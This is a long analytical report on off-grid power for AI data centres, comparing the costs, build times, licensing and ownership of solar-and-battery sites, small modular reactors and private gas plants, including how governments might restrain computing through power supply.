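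Costs vary even more with location. Newkirk and colleagues expect an all-DC site to save 17 per cent, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which implies average costs of about $410 per megawatt-hour for AC sites and $340 for DC sites. These averages cover the whole continental United States, including places with dark winters, and the modelled sites use batteries instead of backup generators. Costs may be lower elsewhere. Brown (2026), in *Solar and batteries can power the world*, calculates that solar and batteries could meet 90 per cent of constant demand for less than €80 per megawatt-hour where four-fifths of the world's people live. That figure includes fuel for backup but relies on the costs he expects in 2030.

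A data centre's owner can afford even the expensive Texan solar plant. In the earlier worked example, paying $130 instead of $61 per megawatt-hour would raise the cost of computing by about 11 per cent. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a 100-megawatt site, the same premium would cost the owner about $400 million over the site's life, roughly as much as opening eight months late. Solar would therefore be worth the premium if it got the site running more than eight months sooner.

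Whether solar is the faster option depends on the alternative. North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* reports a white paper's estimate that a solar site could take as little as 12 to 18 months to build, while a new gas plant takes at least three years. Two of the three companies behind the estimate would gain if many such sites were built. The estimate also compares solar with new turbines, whereas xAI had Colossus 2 running within a year on turbines it could get quickly.

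Newkirk and colleagues estimated the cost of delay from what customers pay to rent AI chips at short notice. With that cost included, all-DC solar sites were the cheapest option in 70 to 89 per cent of American locations, depending on how long a gas plant takes to build. This result, like the Carnegie model's, would weaken if chip rental prices fell.

### The cost of idle chips

An owner could avoid the battery altogether by running the computers only when the sun shines. In the earlier worked example, a gigawatt that runs constantly costs $5.14 billion a year for chips and buildings and $0.53 billion for electricity. If it ran a quarter of the time, the same amount of computing would take four times as many chips and buildings:

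($5.14 billion ÷ 0.25) + $0.53 billion = $21.1 billion

That is 3.7 times the $5.67 billion that constant running costs. An hour on one H100-equivalent would rise from about 70 cents to $2.60.

The same figures show how much an owner should pay to avoid a shutdown. Spread over the 8.76 million megawatt-hours that the gigawatt data centre uses in a year, the chips and buildings cost about $590 per megawatt-hour. Some companies rent generators for more than $300 per megawatt-hour, according to the white paper. That is more than five times a grid price of $60, but it is still cheaper than leaving the chips idle.

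For the rarest shortages, slowing the computers can be cheaper than owning generators. Vernon puts the cost of generators at about $800 per kilowatt and the cost of a data centre, including its servers, at about $40,000 per kilowatt. If generators would supply only 1 per cent of the year's electricity, the owner could instead buy 1 per cent more computing capacity for $400 per kilowatt and slow everything down on the 10 to 20 worst days. Before counting fuel, generators become cheaper once the shortage exceeds about 2 per cent.

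If a site had no generators, an authority would also have no fuel supply to cut. But the site would need enough panels and batteries to cover 98 or 99 per cent of the year, which is practical only in very sunny places.

A data centre can postpone some work until it has enough solar power. Training an AI model can pause and resume from a saved copy, but a customer asking a chatbot a question expects an answer at once. Vernon suggests that companies with several sites could send customers' requests to another region on a cloudy day. The white paper also models a data centre that runs only 90 per cent of the time, which would raise the cost of computing by about 10 per cent. Hausfather told Heatmap that running a data centre this way was probably "a little too heretical for anyone today".

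Idle hours also matter less when the chips are old. If an owner has paid off the racks and can't sell them for much, running them a quarter of the time would cost about $5.25 billion for a full year's work from a gigawatt of chips, slightly less than running new ones constantly. But old chips do less work per hour and per unit of electricity, so this advantage disappears if the new ones are even moderately faster.

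Soluna, which builds data centres beside wind farms, shows how reluctant operators are to let their computers sit idle. Its chief executive, John Belizaire, told a conference that wind farms waste 30 to 40 per cent of their power, which he offers to use. But Soluna still draws on the grid when it needs to, according to Latitude Media, and aims for at least 75 per cent renewable electricity at each site.

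### Solar sites running in 2026

Data centres get most of their solar power through the grid, under contracts with distant solar farms, and little from panels on site. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that solar generation for data centres will grow from about 40 terawatt-hours in 2024 to just over 250 in 2035.

In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data centre running on his off-grid design. He proposed testing it first with cryptocurrency miners and then with AI sites of 1, 10 and 100 megawatts. His company works in this field, so he has an interest in the idea, but he acknowledges that it is unproven. A 500-megawatt site would need about 5 million panels, and he says the software to run such a site reliably does not yet exist.

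The closest thing to an operating solar AI site is in Sparks, Nevada. Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, supplies the power from solar panels and used electric-car batteries, while Crusoe supplies the computing, according to Crusoe (2025). Redwood Materials built the site in just under four months, and it opened in June 2025. The battery can deliver 12 megawatts and store 63 megawatt-hours. Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025) reports that the site has 2,000 AI chips.

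Crusoe (2026) reports that the solar and battery system was available 99.2 per cent of the time over seven months. This is encouraging, but the system was very large for its load. Latitude Media described a one-megawatt data centre with a 20-acre solar field, while Crusoe's figures imply a load of about three megawatts. The battery could run the computers for between 21 and 63 hours at those loads, compared with the 16 hours in the worked example. Customers got 99.9 per cent availability because the site used the grid as a backup.

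The two companies are now expanding the site from 4 computing units to 24, and from a few megawatts to 20, on the same power system. At full load, the battery would last about three hours. Supplying a constant 20 megawatts from solar would take about 500 acres by Reinhardt's ratio, but Fast Company Middle East reports that Redwood probably won't need to add panels. The expanded site will therefore probably get most of its electricity from the grid.

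Much larger projects use solar only as a supplement. Pacifico Energy has permits for a 7.65-gigawatt private grid in Texas, GW Ranch, with up to 750 megawatts of solar panels, according to pv magazine's *Inside the massive private power grids fueling the U.S. data center boom* (2026). The panels would produce about 190 megawatts on average. Gas turbines will generate most of the power, partly because solar would need far more land. GW Ranch covers 8,000 acres, while a constant 7.65 gigawatts of solar power would need about 190,000.

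### Who could own one

Solar equipment works at almost any size. Vernon notes in *The Marginal Energy Source's Past* that it can charge a cordless drill or, with the right additions, power an aluminium smelter. TeslaWatt, a cryptocurrency-mining company, is building an off-grid site at Tonopah, Nevada, from small identical units, each with 56 kilowatts of panels and a 215-kilowatt-hour battery. At a capacity factor of 25 per cent, one unit could supply 14 kilowatts continuously, enough to run about 11 H100s. It would have about 15 hours of storage, nearly the same proportions as the 100-megawatt design.

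A small company could afford such a unit. At S&P Global's prices, the panels and battery would cost about $110,000, though a small buyer would pay more than a utility. Racks of AI chips to use the 14 kilowatts would cost about $210,000 at the prices in the earlier worked example. On a smaller scale, a group of friends who built a tiny solar data centre on a farm faced the same difficulty of obtaining both chips and power equipment. In *We built a solar data center on a farm*, benbyfax thanks the people who generously supplied the GPU, panels and batteries.

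Solar power can increase the capital needed to build a data centre. A 100-megawatt data centre on the grid costs about $2.4 billion to build and equip. Panels and batteries would add about $785 million upfront, or about a third. A combined-cycle gas plant would add only about $230 million upfront, but its owner would have to keep buying fuel.

Companies that can borrow cheaply therefore get cheaper solar power from identical equipment. Spread over 20 years, the $785 million comes to about $105 per megawatt-hour for an established company with a 10 per cent cost of capital, and $143 for a newcomer that pays 15 per cent. The white paper also lists finance as an obstacle, because lenders are wary of the first large project of any kind. The newcomer could let another company own the power plant, as Crusoe does at Sparks, but that company could then interrupt its computing.

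Large companies can also buy small units in bulk. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a satellite image from July showed 720 of Tesla's Megapack batteries at xAI's Memphis hub.

Land is less of a barrier. According to pv magazine, TeslaWatt has bought 1,000 hectares (about 2,500 acres). By Reinhardt's ratio, that is enough land to supply a constant 100 megawatts. By March 2026 the company had installed 10 megawatt-hours of batteries, enough for a constant supply of well under one megawatt. Buying enough AI chips to use the full 100 megawatts would cost about $1.5 billion.

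## Running a data centre on small modular reactors

A nuclear reactor produces the same power day and night, which suits a data centre, and it needs very little land, but it is slow and expensive to build. No small modular reactor yet operates commercially in the United States, according to TechRadar's *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*. Unlike a solar field or a gas turbine, a reactor needs a national regulator's permission at almost every stage.

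### The designs on offer

"Modular" means that a reactor is assembled from large ready-made pieces, and sometimes also that identical reactors are added to a site one at a time. The provincial utility Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first SMR in the G7 at Darlington, Ontario. Workers set the reactor's foundation in place as a single module in April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). They first had to dig a 35-metre shaft for it.

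The designs differ mainly in what carries heat away from the fuel:

- Light-water reactors use ordinary water, as most large reactors do. Darlington's BWRX-300, made by GE Vernova Hitachi, runs on a type of fuel that already has a licence.
- Gas-cooled reactors use helium. X-energy's Xe-100 turns 200 megawatts of heat into 80 megawatts of electricity. Its fuel consists of uranium grains sealed in several protective layers.
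- Molten-salt reactors use liquid salt. Kairos Power runs the salt past solid fuel, while some other developers dissolve the uranium in it.
- Sodium-cooled reactors use liquid metal, which carries heat well without high pressure but burns in air. TerraPower's Natrium and Oklo's Aurora are the best-known American designs.
- Microreactors, of up to about 20 megawatts, may use any of these coolants. Their makers hope to deliver them by lorry.

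Every reactor has to stop sometimes. A light-water reactor usually shuts down for a few weeks every one to two years to refuel. The Xe-100 can refuel while running, but it still has to stop for maintenance. A one-gigawatt campus with no grid connection would therefore need a spare reactor.

| Design | Output of one unit | Units for 1 gigawatt | With a spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natrium (sodium) | 345 MW | 3 | 4 |
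| BWRX-300 (light-water) | 300 MW | 4 | 5 |
| Linglong One (light-water) | 125 MW | 8 | 9 |
| Xe-100 (gas) | 80 MW | 13 | 14 |
| NuScale (light-water) | 77 MW | 13 | 14 |
| Aurora (sodium) | 75 MW | 14 | 15 |
| A 5-megawatt microreactor | 5 MW | 200 | about 210 |

Small reactors need less spare capacity. A campus that runs on a single one-gigawatt reactor would need a second as a spare, doubling its capacity. Fourteen NuScale units, including a spare, would have only 8 per cent more capacity than the campus uses. *Techno-Economic Analysis of Advanced Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Asuega-Souza, 2022) models three plants of about a gigawatt: one with twelve light-water units, one with four gas-cooled units and one with five molten-salt units. With one unit stopped, they would supply 847, 786 and 800 megawatts respectively.

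An owner might save money by not building a fifth reactor as a spare. When one of four BWRX-300s is off, the other three supply 900 megawatts, leaving the campus 100 megawatts short. If each unit stopped for 20 days every 18 months, the idle chips and buildings would cost about $75 million a year, at the $590 per megawatt-hour worked out earlier. A fifth reactor would cost about $370 million a year at Darlington's average budgeted price. Using gas generators or the grid during those weeks would probably be cheaper than leaving the chips idle or building the extra reactor.

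### Size against repetition

Large reactors are cheaper per kilowatt because a plant's cost rises more slowly than its output. Engineers often estimate the relationship as:

cost ∝ output^0.6

By this rule, a 300-megawatt reactor costs 44 per cent as much as a 1,200-megawatt one but produces only 25 per cent as much power. Each kilowatt is therefore 1.74 times as expensive. SMR developers hope to close the gap by building the same reactor many times, so that workers and suppliers become faster and waste less. How many they would have to build depends on how much the cost falls each time the total number doubles:

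| Fall in cost with each doubling | Units built before the small reactor catches up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 5% | about 1,800 |

These figures unduly favour the small reactor because they assume that the large one gets no cheaper. China has 58 reactors in operation and approved about ten more a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*. Most are large. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025) describes research that uses China as evidence that nuclear costs need not rise as a country builds more reactors, provided it keeps to standardised designs. A country that orders enough reactors can therefore build large ones and still benefit from repetition.

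Orders for small reactors are spread thinly across many designs. Investors in the United States have put tens of billions of dollars into more than 50 SMR designs, according to United Daily News' *中國大陸年底前 將啟動全球首座陸上SMR並達成商轉*. Most of these designs can't reach even six units unless others drop out.

SMRs look more competitive where large reactor projects have gone badly. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 gigawatts, or more than $13,000 per kilowatt. A small reactor finished on time might cost less per kilowatt than Vogtle, even if it cost more than a well-run large reactor.

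### Ontario, Utah and Hainan

OPG has budgeted C$20.9 billion for four BWRX-300s at Darlington. At the exchange rate World Nuclear News uses for the first unit, that is about US$14.7 billion for 1,200 megawatts, or US$12,200 per kilowatt. The first unit's budget is C$7.7 billion, or US$18,000 per kilowatt. That budget includes C$1.6 billion for infrastructure that all four units will share, according to Joule Post's *SMR Power Costs US$0.13 to US$0.19 per kWh* (2026).

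The budget already assumes that reactors will become much cheaper as more are built. Excluding shared infrastructure, the first reactor costs C$6.1 billion. The remaining C$13.2 billion allows C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28 per cent less than the first. To meet that budget, the cost per reactor would have to fall by about a fifth each time the number built doubles, which is roughly the rate at which solar panel prices have fallen.

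In November 2026 OPG announced that the first unit would go over budget and miss its opening date of October 2030. OPG expects a new estimate by mid-2027. The Vanguard USA's *OPG* reports that this was the second delay, since OPG had suggested in 2021 that the reactor could be ready by 2028. OPG blames unfinished engineering by GE Vernova Hitachi. If that is right, some of the extra cost is for design work that later units can reuse. But US$12,200 per kilowatt is now probably too low.

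The Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of small-town utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, planned to build six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors at a federal laboratory in Idaho. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The expected price of the power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after a federal subsidy worth about $30 per megawatt-hour. Utilities had signed up for only about a quarter of the output, and the partners cancelled the project that November, before construction began.

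Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favours nuclear power, considers reactors of 300 to 1,000 megawatts a good fit for municipal utilities. The Idaho plant was about that size, and municipal utilities still couldn't bear the risk. *SMRs: Still Too Expensive, Too Slow and Too Risky* argues that the few small reactors built or started so far have had the same delays and overruns as large ones.

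China's Linglong One, on the island of Hainan, allows a more direct comparison because China is building it beside two large reactors. Work on the first large unit began in March 2021, and it entered commercial operation in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026). Work on Linglong One began in July 2021, and in October 2026 it had no fuel and was still undergoing tests at high temperature and pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* (2026). Linglong One has about a tenth of the large reactor's output, but it has already taken more than five years to build, compared with five and a half for the large reactor.

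The two large reactors cost about $5.9 billion for 2,400 megawatts, or roughly $2,500 per kilowatt. China has not published Linglong One's cost. United Daily News cites a Carnegie Endowment estimate that it cost twice as much per kilowatt to build as a large reactor and that its electricity costs 50 per cent more. The 0.6 rule would predict a construction cost about two and a half times as high per kilowatt, slightly more than the estimate.

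Linglong One is the first of its kind, whereas China had already built reactors of the same design as the one next to it. Zhao (2026), in *Can China Turn Its Small Modular Reactor Ambitions into Commercial Reality?*, expects China to find commercial success harder than the engineering. Even if Linglong One cost twice as much per kilowatt as a large Chinese reactor, it would cost less than half as much per kilowatt as Darlington.

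### What a megawatt-hour costs

One kilowatt of reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces 7.88 megawatt-hours a year. Suppose the plant lasts 60 years and its owner has a 10 per cent cost of capital, which gives a yearly payment of 0.1003 times the purchase price. Fuel, staff and upkeep add about $30 per megawatt-hour, roughly what existing American reactors spend. At Darlington's average budgeted cost, the power comes to:

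($12,200 × 0.1003 ÷ 7.88) + $30 = $185 per megawatt-hour

Joule Post calculates $130 to $190 from the same budget and puts new large reactors at $140 to $220, citing the investment bank Lazard. Most of the cost is the return that investors expect, so the owner's identity matters a great deal:

| Cost of capital | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 5% (a state-owned utility) | $112 |
| 10% (an established company) | $185 |
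| 15% (a newcomer) | $262 |

An established company would pay $185 for power from small modular reactors, about three times the $61 for power from a combined-cycle gas plant and more than S&P Global's figure of $130 for solar panels and batteries in Texas. In the earlier worked example, paying $185 instead of $60 would raise the cost of computing by about 19 per cent, which a profitable data centre could bear.

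The wait for a reactor is a bigger problem than its price. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a 100-megawatt site, the premium for nuclear power over gas would cost the owner about as much as opening 15 months late. A reactor would therefore be worth the premium only if it came into service at least 15 months before a gas plant, but it will come into service years after one. Companies that want nuclear power for other reasons, such as climate targets, still need another source of power until the 2030s.

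A reactor also ties up more money. Five BWRX-300s would cost about $18 billion at the average budgeted price, compared with $24 billion for the one-gigawatt data centre and its chips. Few companies could borrow that much, and governments have had to help even the utilities. Michigan Public's *Small modular reactors, big dreams* (2026) reports that Canada's federal government has promised $2 billion for Darlington. In the United States, the Department of Energy chose TVA and the reactor company Holtec to receive up to $400 million each, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*.

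### What the technology companies have signed

Google, Amazon and Meta have signed agreements with reactor developers, but none of the reactors was producing power for a data centre in late 2026.

| Companies | Agreement | Progress by late 2026 | First power planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos | 500 MW by 2035, starting with up to 50 MW at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Construction permit for the Oak Ridge plant; a test reactor that makes no electricity under construction nearby | 2030 |
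| Amazon and X-energy | More than 5 GW by 2039, starting with 320 MW in Washington State | Planned; X-energy's permit is for a different site | 2030s |
| Meta and TerraPower | Up to eight Natrium units | Announced in January 2026; TerraPower's permit is for a different site | 2032 |
| Meta and Oklo | Up to 1.2 GW in Ohio | Announced in January 2026 | 2030 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved several commercial projects in 2026. TerraPower received a construction permit in March for a plant in Wyoming. TVA received one in September for a BWRX-300 at Clinch River, Tennessee, but has not announced when construction will start, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. X-energy received one in November for four reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. Dow has not decided whether to pay for them, according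 to volny.centrum.cz's *AI má obrovský hlad po elektřině*.

The stated size of an agreement can be misleading. TechRadar describes Amazon as committed to buying 5 gigawatts from X-energy, while volny.centrum.cz describes the two companies as working on the possibility of deploying that much. The weaker description better fits the progress so far, since the first 320 megawatts is about 6 per cent of the total.

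The agreements also do little to take data centres off the grid. Google will get its power through TVA, and Amazon's partner in Washington State is Energy Northwest, a public power agency. Meta's reactors would feed the regional grid. Blue Energy has proposed BWRX-300s that would supply data centres in Texas directly, according to TechRadar's *America's first approved BWRX-300 could open a new nuclear race*, but the company is still applying for permission.

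### Licences, guards and fuel

A government can stop a reactor project at several points before the reactor produces power. At Darlington, the Canadian regulator has licensed OPG to build only one of the four planned reactors. The licence has three hold points, where work must wait until the regulator is satisfied, and OPG had passed one by March 2026, according to OKdiario's *Canada just lowered a 953-ton reactor into a 35-meter shaft*. OPG then needs a separate operating licence, which the regulator can grant only after a public hearing. American developers usually need two licences as well.

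The state often licenses the staff too. The first 34 operators at Linglong One received their licences in March 2025, more than a year before the reactor was due to be fuelled, according to China News Service's *“玲龙一号”装料在即* (2026). American nuclear plants must keep armed guards on duty day and night and check the background of anyone who enters the protected area unescorted. The NRC stations inspectors at each operating plant. Much of this is the permanent security that Winner expected nuclear power to bring.

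Owners must also account for their nuclear material. They record each fuel assembly as it arrives, moves or leaves, check the stock regularly and report the results to the national authority. In countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies those records. Its inspectors count fuel, fix seals to equipment and install cameras so that nobody can divert material to a bomb unnoticed. The United States, China and the other recognised nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, and the agency inspects few of those sites. International inspectors might therefore never visit an American data centre with its own reactor.

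Four groups enrich nearly all the world's uranium for reactor fuel: one Russian, one Chinese, one French, and Urenco, a British-Dutch-German partnership. Existing reactors use uranium with less than 5 per cent of the isotope that fissions easily. Most of the gas-cooled, salt-cooled and sodium-cooled designs need between 5 and 20 per cent, and that fuel is much scarcer. The only American plant producing it had delivered about 900 kilograms by mid-2025, while one Natrium reactor needs many tonnes. In 2022, TerraPower delayed its Wyoming plant by at least two years after the invasion of Ukraine ruled out Russian supplies.

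Withholding fuel from a reactor is a slow way to interrupt computing. A gas plant stops soon after its pipeline closes, whereas a light-water reactor can run for a year or two on the fuel it already has. A regulator's order to shut down works much faster, and the operators have good reason to obey, since they could lose their licences or face prosecution.

A nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down over safety, security or missing nuclear material, but it has no authority over what a customer's computers are doing. An American court would probably overturn a shutdown that used safety as a pretext for regulating AI. A government that wanted to use reactor licences to control computing would need a new law, though it would already have inspectors on site to enforce it.

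### How American licensing changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. He gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The commission took 14 months to approve construction at Clinch River, according to TechRadar.

Critics think this speed compromised safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told TechRadar that the NRC approved X-energy's Texas project only by postponing critical safety questions. He also objects that the reactor has no conventional containment building and relies on its fuel to hold in radioactive material. The NRC can still refuse an operating licence later, but that may be hard once the owner has spent billions.

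The larger change let other parts of the government authorise reactors. The Department of Energy has long been able to approve certain reactors without an NRC licence. Under Trump's orders, it started a programme for privately funded test reactors, including some outside its laboratories, which aimed to have three sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. He also told the department to put privately funded reactors on its land to power AI data centres, and to have the first running within 30 months. In July 2025 it selected four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and power plants.

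The Army has a similar role on its bases. Trump ordered it to have a reactor operating at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, and to regulate that reactor itself. Through its Janus programme, the Army plans to buy power from microreactors that private companies would own and run. In November 2025 it named nine possible sites.

These routes avoid the NRC, but they give the president more direct control. The NRC is by law an independent commission, though Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025, whereas the Department of Energy and the Army answer to the president. On federal land, the executive branch can be both landlord and regulator, and on a military base it is also the customer. A company that built its data centre there would avoid a long licensing process, but the government could end its lease.

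### Would small reactors disperse control?

If small modular reactors supplied data centres directly, the local utility could no longer make the data centres wait for a connection or cut them off. The reactors would also be subject to a national regulator that has no authority over gas turbines or solar panels. This would shift some of the ability to restrain data centres from cities and states to national governments.

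Small reactor projects in Russia, China and Ontario have public owners, who can wait decades for a return, which a start-up can't. Michigan Public notes that Russia and China already have working small reactors. Russia's state nuclear company owns its floating plant, and Huaneng, a Chinese state company, controls the gas-cooled reactor that entered commercial operation in December 2023. OPG, owned by the province of Ontario, has the majority stake at Darlington, and two public investment funds have committed money for minority stakes.

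Supporters of microreactors argue in response that these controls suit large plants, each of which is a separate construction project, and that a regulator could approve a mass-produced reactor once and then let customers install it with little further review. Trump has ordered the NRC to create a process for licensing microreactors in high volumes and to consider general licences, under which anyone who meets set conditions can use a device without applying individually. A five-megawatt reactor could power about 3,800 H100s. Some designs would run for several years without refuelling, so withholding fuel might take years to have any effect.

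A microreactor's cost depends almost entirely on mass production. By the 0.6 rule, a five-megawatt reactor would cost about five times as much per kilowatt as a 300-megawatt one. At Darlington's average cost, that comes to about $310 million, four times the price of the chips it could run. If costs fell by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled, the maker would match Darlington's cost per kilowatt after about 160 units. If they fell by 10 per cent, it would need nearly 50,000. The rule is only a rough guide over such a wide range of sizes, and a sealed, factory-built reactor may well be simpler than it implies. Nobody has yet built enough microreactors to know how quickly costs would fall.

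Lighter licensing would also leave the maker with a lot of control. A company that fuels reactors in its factory, monitors them remotely and collects them when the fuel runs out would know where every reactor was and could refuse to replace any of them. A government could then regulate a few factories instead of thousands of sites, much as it can already restrict AI chips through the few companies that make them. The government would lose that control only if many companies could make the reactors and obtain enriched uranium for them. Governments have spent decades preventing the spread of enrichment because the same equipment can make material for bombs.

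## What is being built off the grid, and who owns it

Solar sites are still small and new reactors are years away, so most data centre developers who want their own power are building gas plants. Counts of their projects range from about 10 gigawatts to almost 190, mainly because they measure different things. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas, June 2026), a report from the research firm Cleanview, includes every American data centre that plans to generate power behind the meter, even if it will also use the grid. Occam Edge, which analyses infrastructure risk, counts only projects that will rely mainly on on-site power, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) uses a list of proposed gas plants from the research firm BloombergNEF. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter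 Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts binding equipment orders instead of announcements. S&P Global adds up the size of the data centres, not of their power plants.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Number | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occam Edge | July | 12 projects | 10.6 GW |
| Holbrook and colleagues | September | – | 75 GW |
| Thomas | June | 59 data centres | 90 GW |
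| Day and Chediak | August | 99 gas plants | 126 GW |
| S&P Global | March | 130 data centres | 186 GW |

Occam Edge's count now looks low. Three of the sites meant to run on their own power (GW Ranch and Frontier in Texas, and Project Jupiter in New Mexico) would together generate 12.7 gigawatts if completed.

Only 2.2 per cent of the capacity on Thomas's list, or about 2 gigawatts, was operating in June. Another 1.2 per cent was under construction, 36 per cent had permits and 60 per cent had only been announced. A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that the developer of a proposed 560-megawatt plant in Texas paid a $900 fee and received a permit in less than four weeks. The developer of another Texan campus, Nexus Hubbard, applied for a permit covering 5,230 megawatts of generators but had contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 megawatts.

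Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* reported in October that the operating total had nearly doubled since then, and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That implies almost 4 gigawatts in operation, already more than the 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts Thomas had expected by the end of the year. Newsroom America's October figure is higher, at 4.9 gigawatts. Some of the increase may come from better searching, since Cleanview now updates its list every day.

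### Degrees of independence

A site can be behind the meter and still depend heavily on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues compare several ways to supply a data centre that needs 1,000 megawatts. One has 250 megawatts of its own generation and a grid connection large enough for the whole site. If the utility disconnected it, three-quarters of the computing would have to stop, unless the site had backup generators. Another has 1,200 megawatts of generation and can import only 250 megawatts from the grid. The utility could disconnect that site without stopping any computing, but if its own plant failed, it would lose three-quarters of its power.

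Some sites can export surplus power to the grid but can't import any. They are still not off-grid, because their generators remain electrically connected to the grid and respond to disturbances on it.

### Why most of it runs on gas

Thomas identified the makers of the equipment that developers have installed or have permits for, which totals about 27 gigawatts. Gas turbines and engines from four companies account for 80 per cent, and fuel cells from Bloom Energy for another 14 per cent. Bloom's fuel cells make electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning fuel, which greatly reduces local air pollution, but they still need natural gas. All other equipment, including solar panels and reactors, makes up the remaining 6 per cent.

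S&P Global puts gas's share of announced on-site generation somewhat lower, at a little over 80 per cent. The difference probably reflects promises about later phases. Fermi America, a Texas developer, has announced four large reactors, but its first 2 gigawatts would come entirely from gas. In February, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, the first edition of Thomas's report, found that almost no developers planned to build renewables in the short term.

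Batteries are common at these sites, where they mostly support the gas plant. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, a power supplier, said in July that its data centre clients install batteries with about half the power capacity of their gas generators. Meta's planned 350-megawatt gas plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, includes an unusually large set of batteries, which could replace the plant's output for about two hours.

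Gas suits developers partly because a plant can run day and night on little land. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes the minor role of renewables to their intermittent output and greater need for land. Gas plants can also be quick to install. GE Vernova claims that it can install a trailer-mounted 35-megawatt turbine in 14 days, while the largest turbines take a year or two to install after a wait of several years for delivery. The fuel is also often nearby, as five states, most of them close to major gas fields, have 83 per cent of the capacity on Thomas's list.

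Gabriel Collins of Rice University calculated for The Texas Tribune that GW Ranch would burn 1 to 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full output. That is 4 to 7 per cent of what the Permian Basin, the surrounding oil and gas region, produced in 2025.

Gas turbines and engines also make a small private grid easier to protect from short circuits. A short circuit causes a surge of current, which trips a breaker that cuts off the damaged section. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault. The electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and fuel cells limit those sources to between 1.2 and 2 times, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker. An off-grid solar site can add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply the missing surge, but they increase the cost.

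Even an inefficient gas plant can pay for itself quickly by the standards of power stations. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of off-grid computing equipment would cost about $5 billion, which an AI developer could earn back in roughly 20 days by selling its models' output. That assumes a boom in which each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year. Thomas estimates a data centre's revenue at $10 to $12 billion a year. At that rate, the plant would pay for itself in five or six months, not counting other costs.

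### Who is behind the largest projects

Amazon confirmed in August that it was financially backing GW Ranch, a private gas plant for new data centers, according to CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres*. With 35 turbines, the plant would be larger than any gas plant now operating in the United States. Chevron is building another gas plant for Microsoft about 30 miles away. Chevron's partner Joulent, which belongs to the investment firm Engine No. 1, secured scarce turbines years before it signed any customers, according to Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026).

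| Project | Planned power | Source | Developer or power supplier | Computing customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Matador, Texas | up to 17 GW | Gas, later nuclear | Fermi America | None by mid-2026 |
| Joule campus, Utah | 12 GW | Gas | Joule Capital Partners | None by mid-2026 |
| GW Ranch, Texas | 7.65 GW | Gas, some solar | Pacifico Energy | Amazon |
| Microsoft campus, Texas | 2.7 GW | Gas | Chevron and Joulent | Microsoft |
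| Project Jade, Wyoming | 2.7 GW | Gas, including fuel cells | Crusoe and Tallgrass | Probably Google |
| Frontier, Texas | 2.58 GW | Gas | Vantage and VoltaGrid | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Gas fuel cells | Stack and BorderPlex | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 GW at first | Gas | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee and Mississippi | 1.5 GW running in mid-2026 | Gas | xAI | xAI, Anthropic and Google |

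The entry for Project Jade is an inference. Holbrook and colleagues report that Google will use 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming, the same amount that Thomas lists for Jade.

Power has moved off the grid, but ownership of the computing has stayed with the largest companies. In June, xAI had three-quarters of the operating capacity on Thomas's list. Most of the rest was at Abilene, which provides computing for OpenAI. Anthropic has since become one of the largest buyers of on-site gas power, according to Cleanview.

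Independent developers own some of these projects, but the most ambitious have struggled. Fermi wanted to build the world's largest data centre. By April its shares had fallen more than 78 per cent and its chief executive had left, Latitude Media reported. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* says satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months because Fermi couldn't raise the money without a tenant. The developers of Homer City, a 4.5-gigawatt project in Pennsylvania, had no main customer in mid-2026 either.

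Nebius, which rents out AI chips, comes closest to being a successful independent owner. It plans to run a site at Vineland, New Jersey, on 328 megawatts of fuel cells. But it has sold Microsoft 300 megawatts of the site's computing capacity in a five-year, $17.4 billion deal, so it is in much the same position as IREN. None of the 15 projects that Thomas describes in detail belongs to a small owner. Even the smallest, at 132 megawatts, belongs to Vantage, which is also building Frontier.

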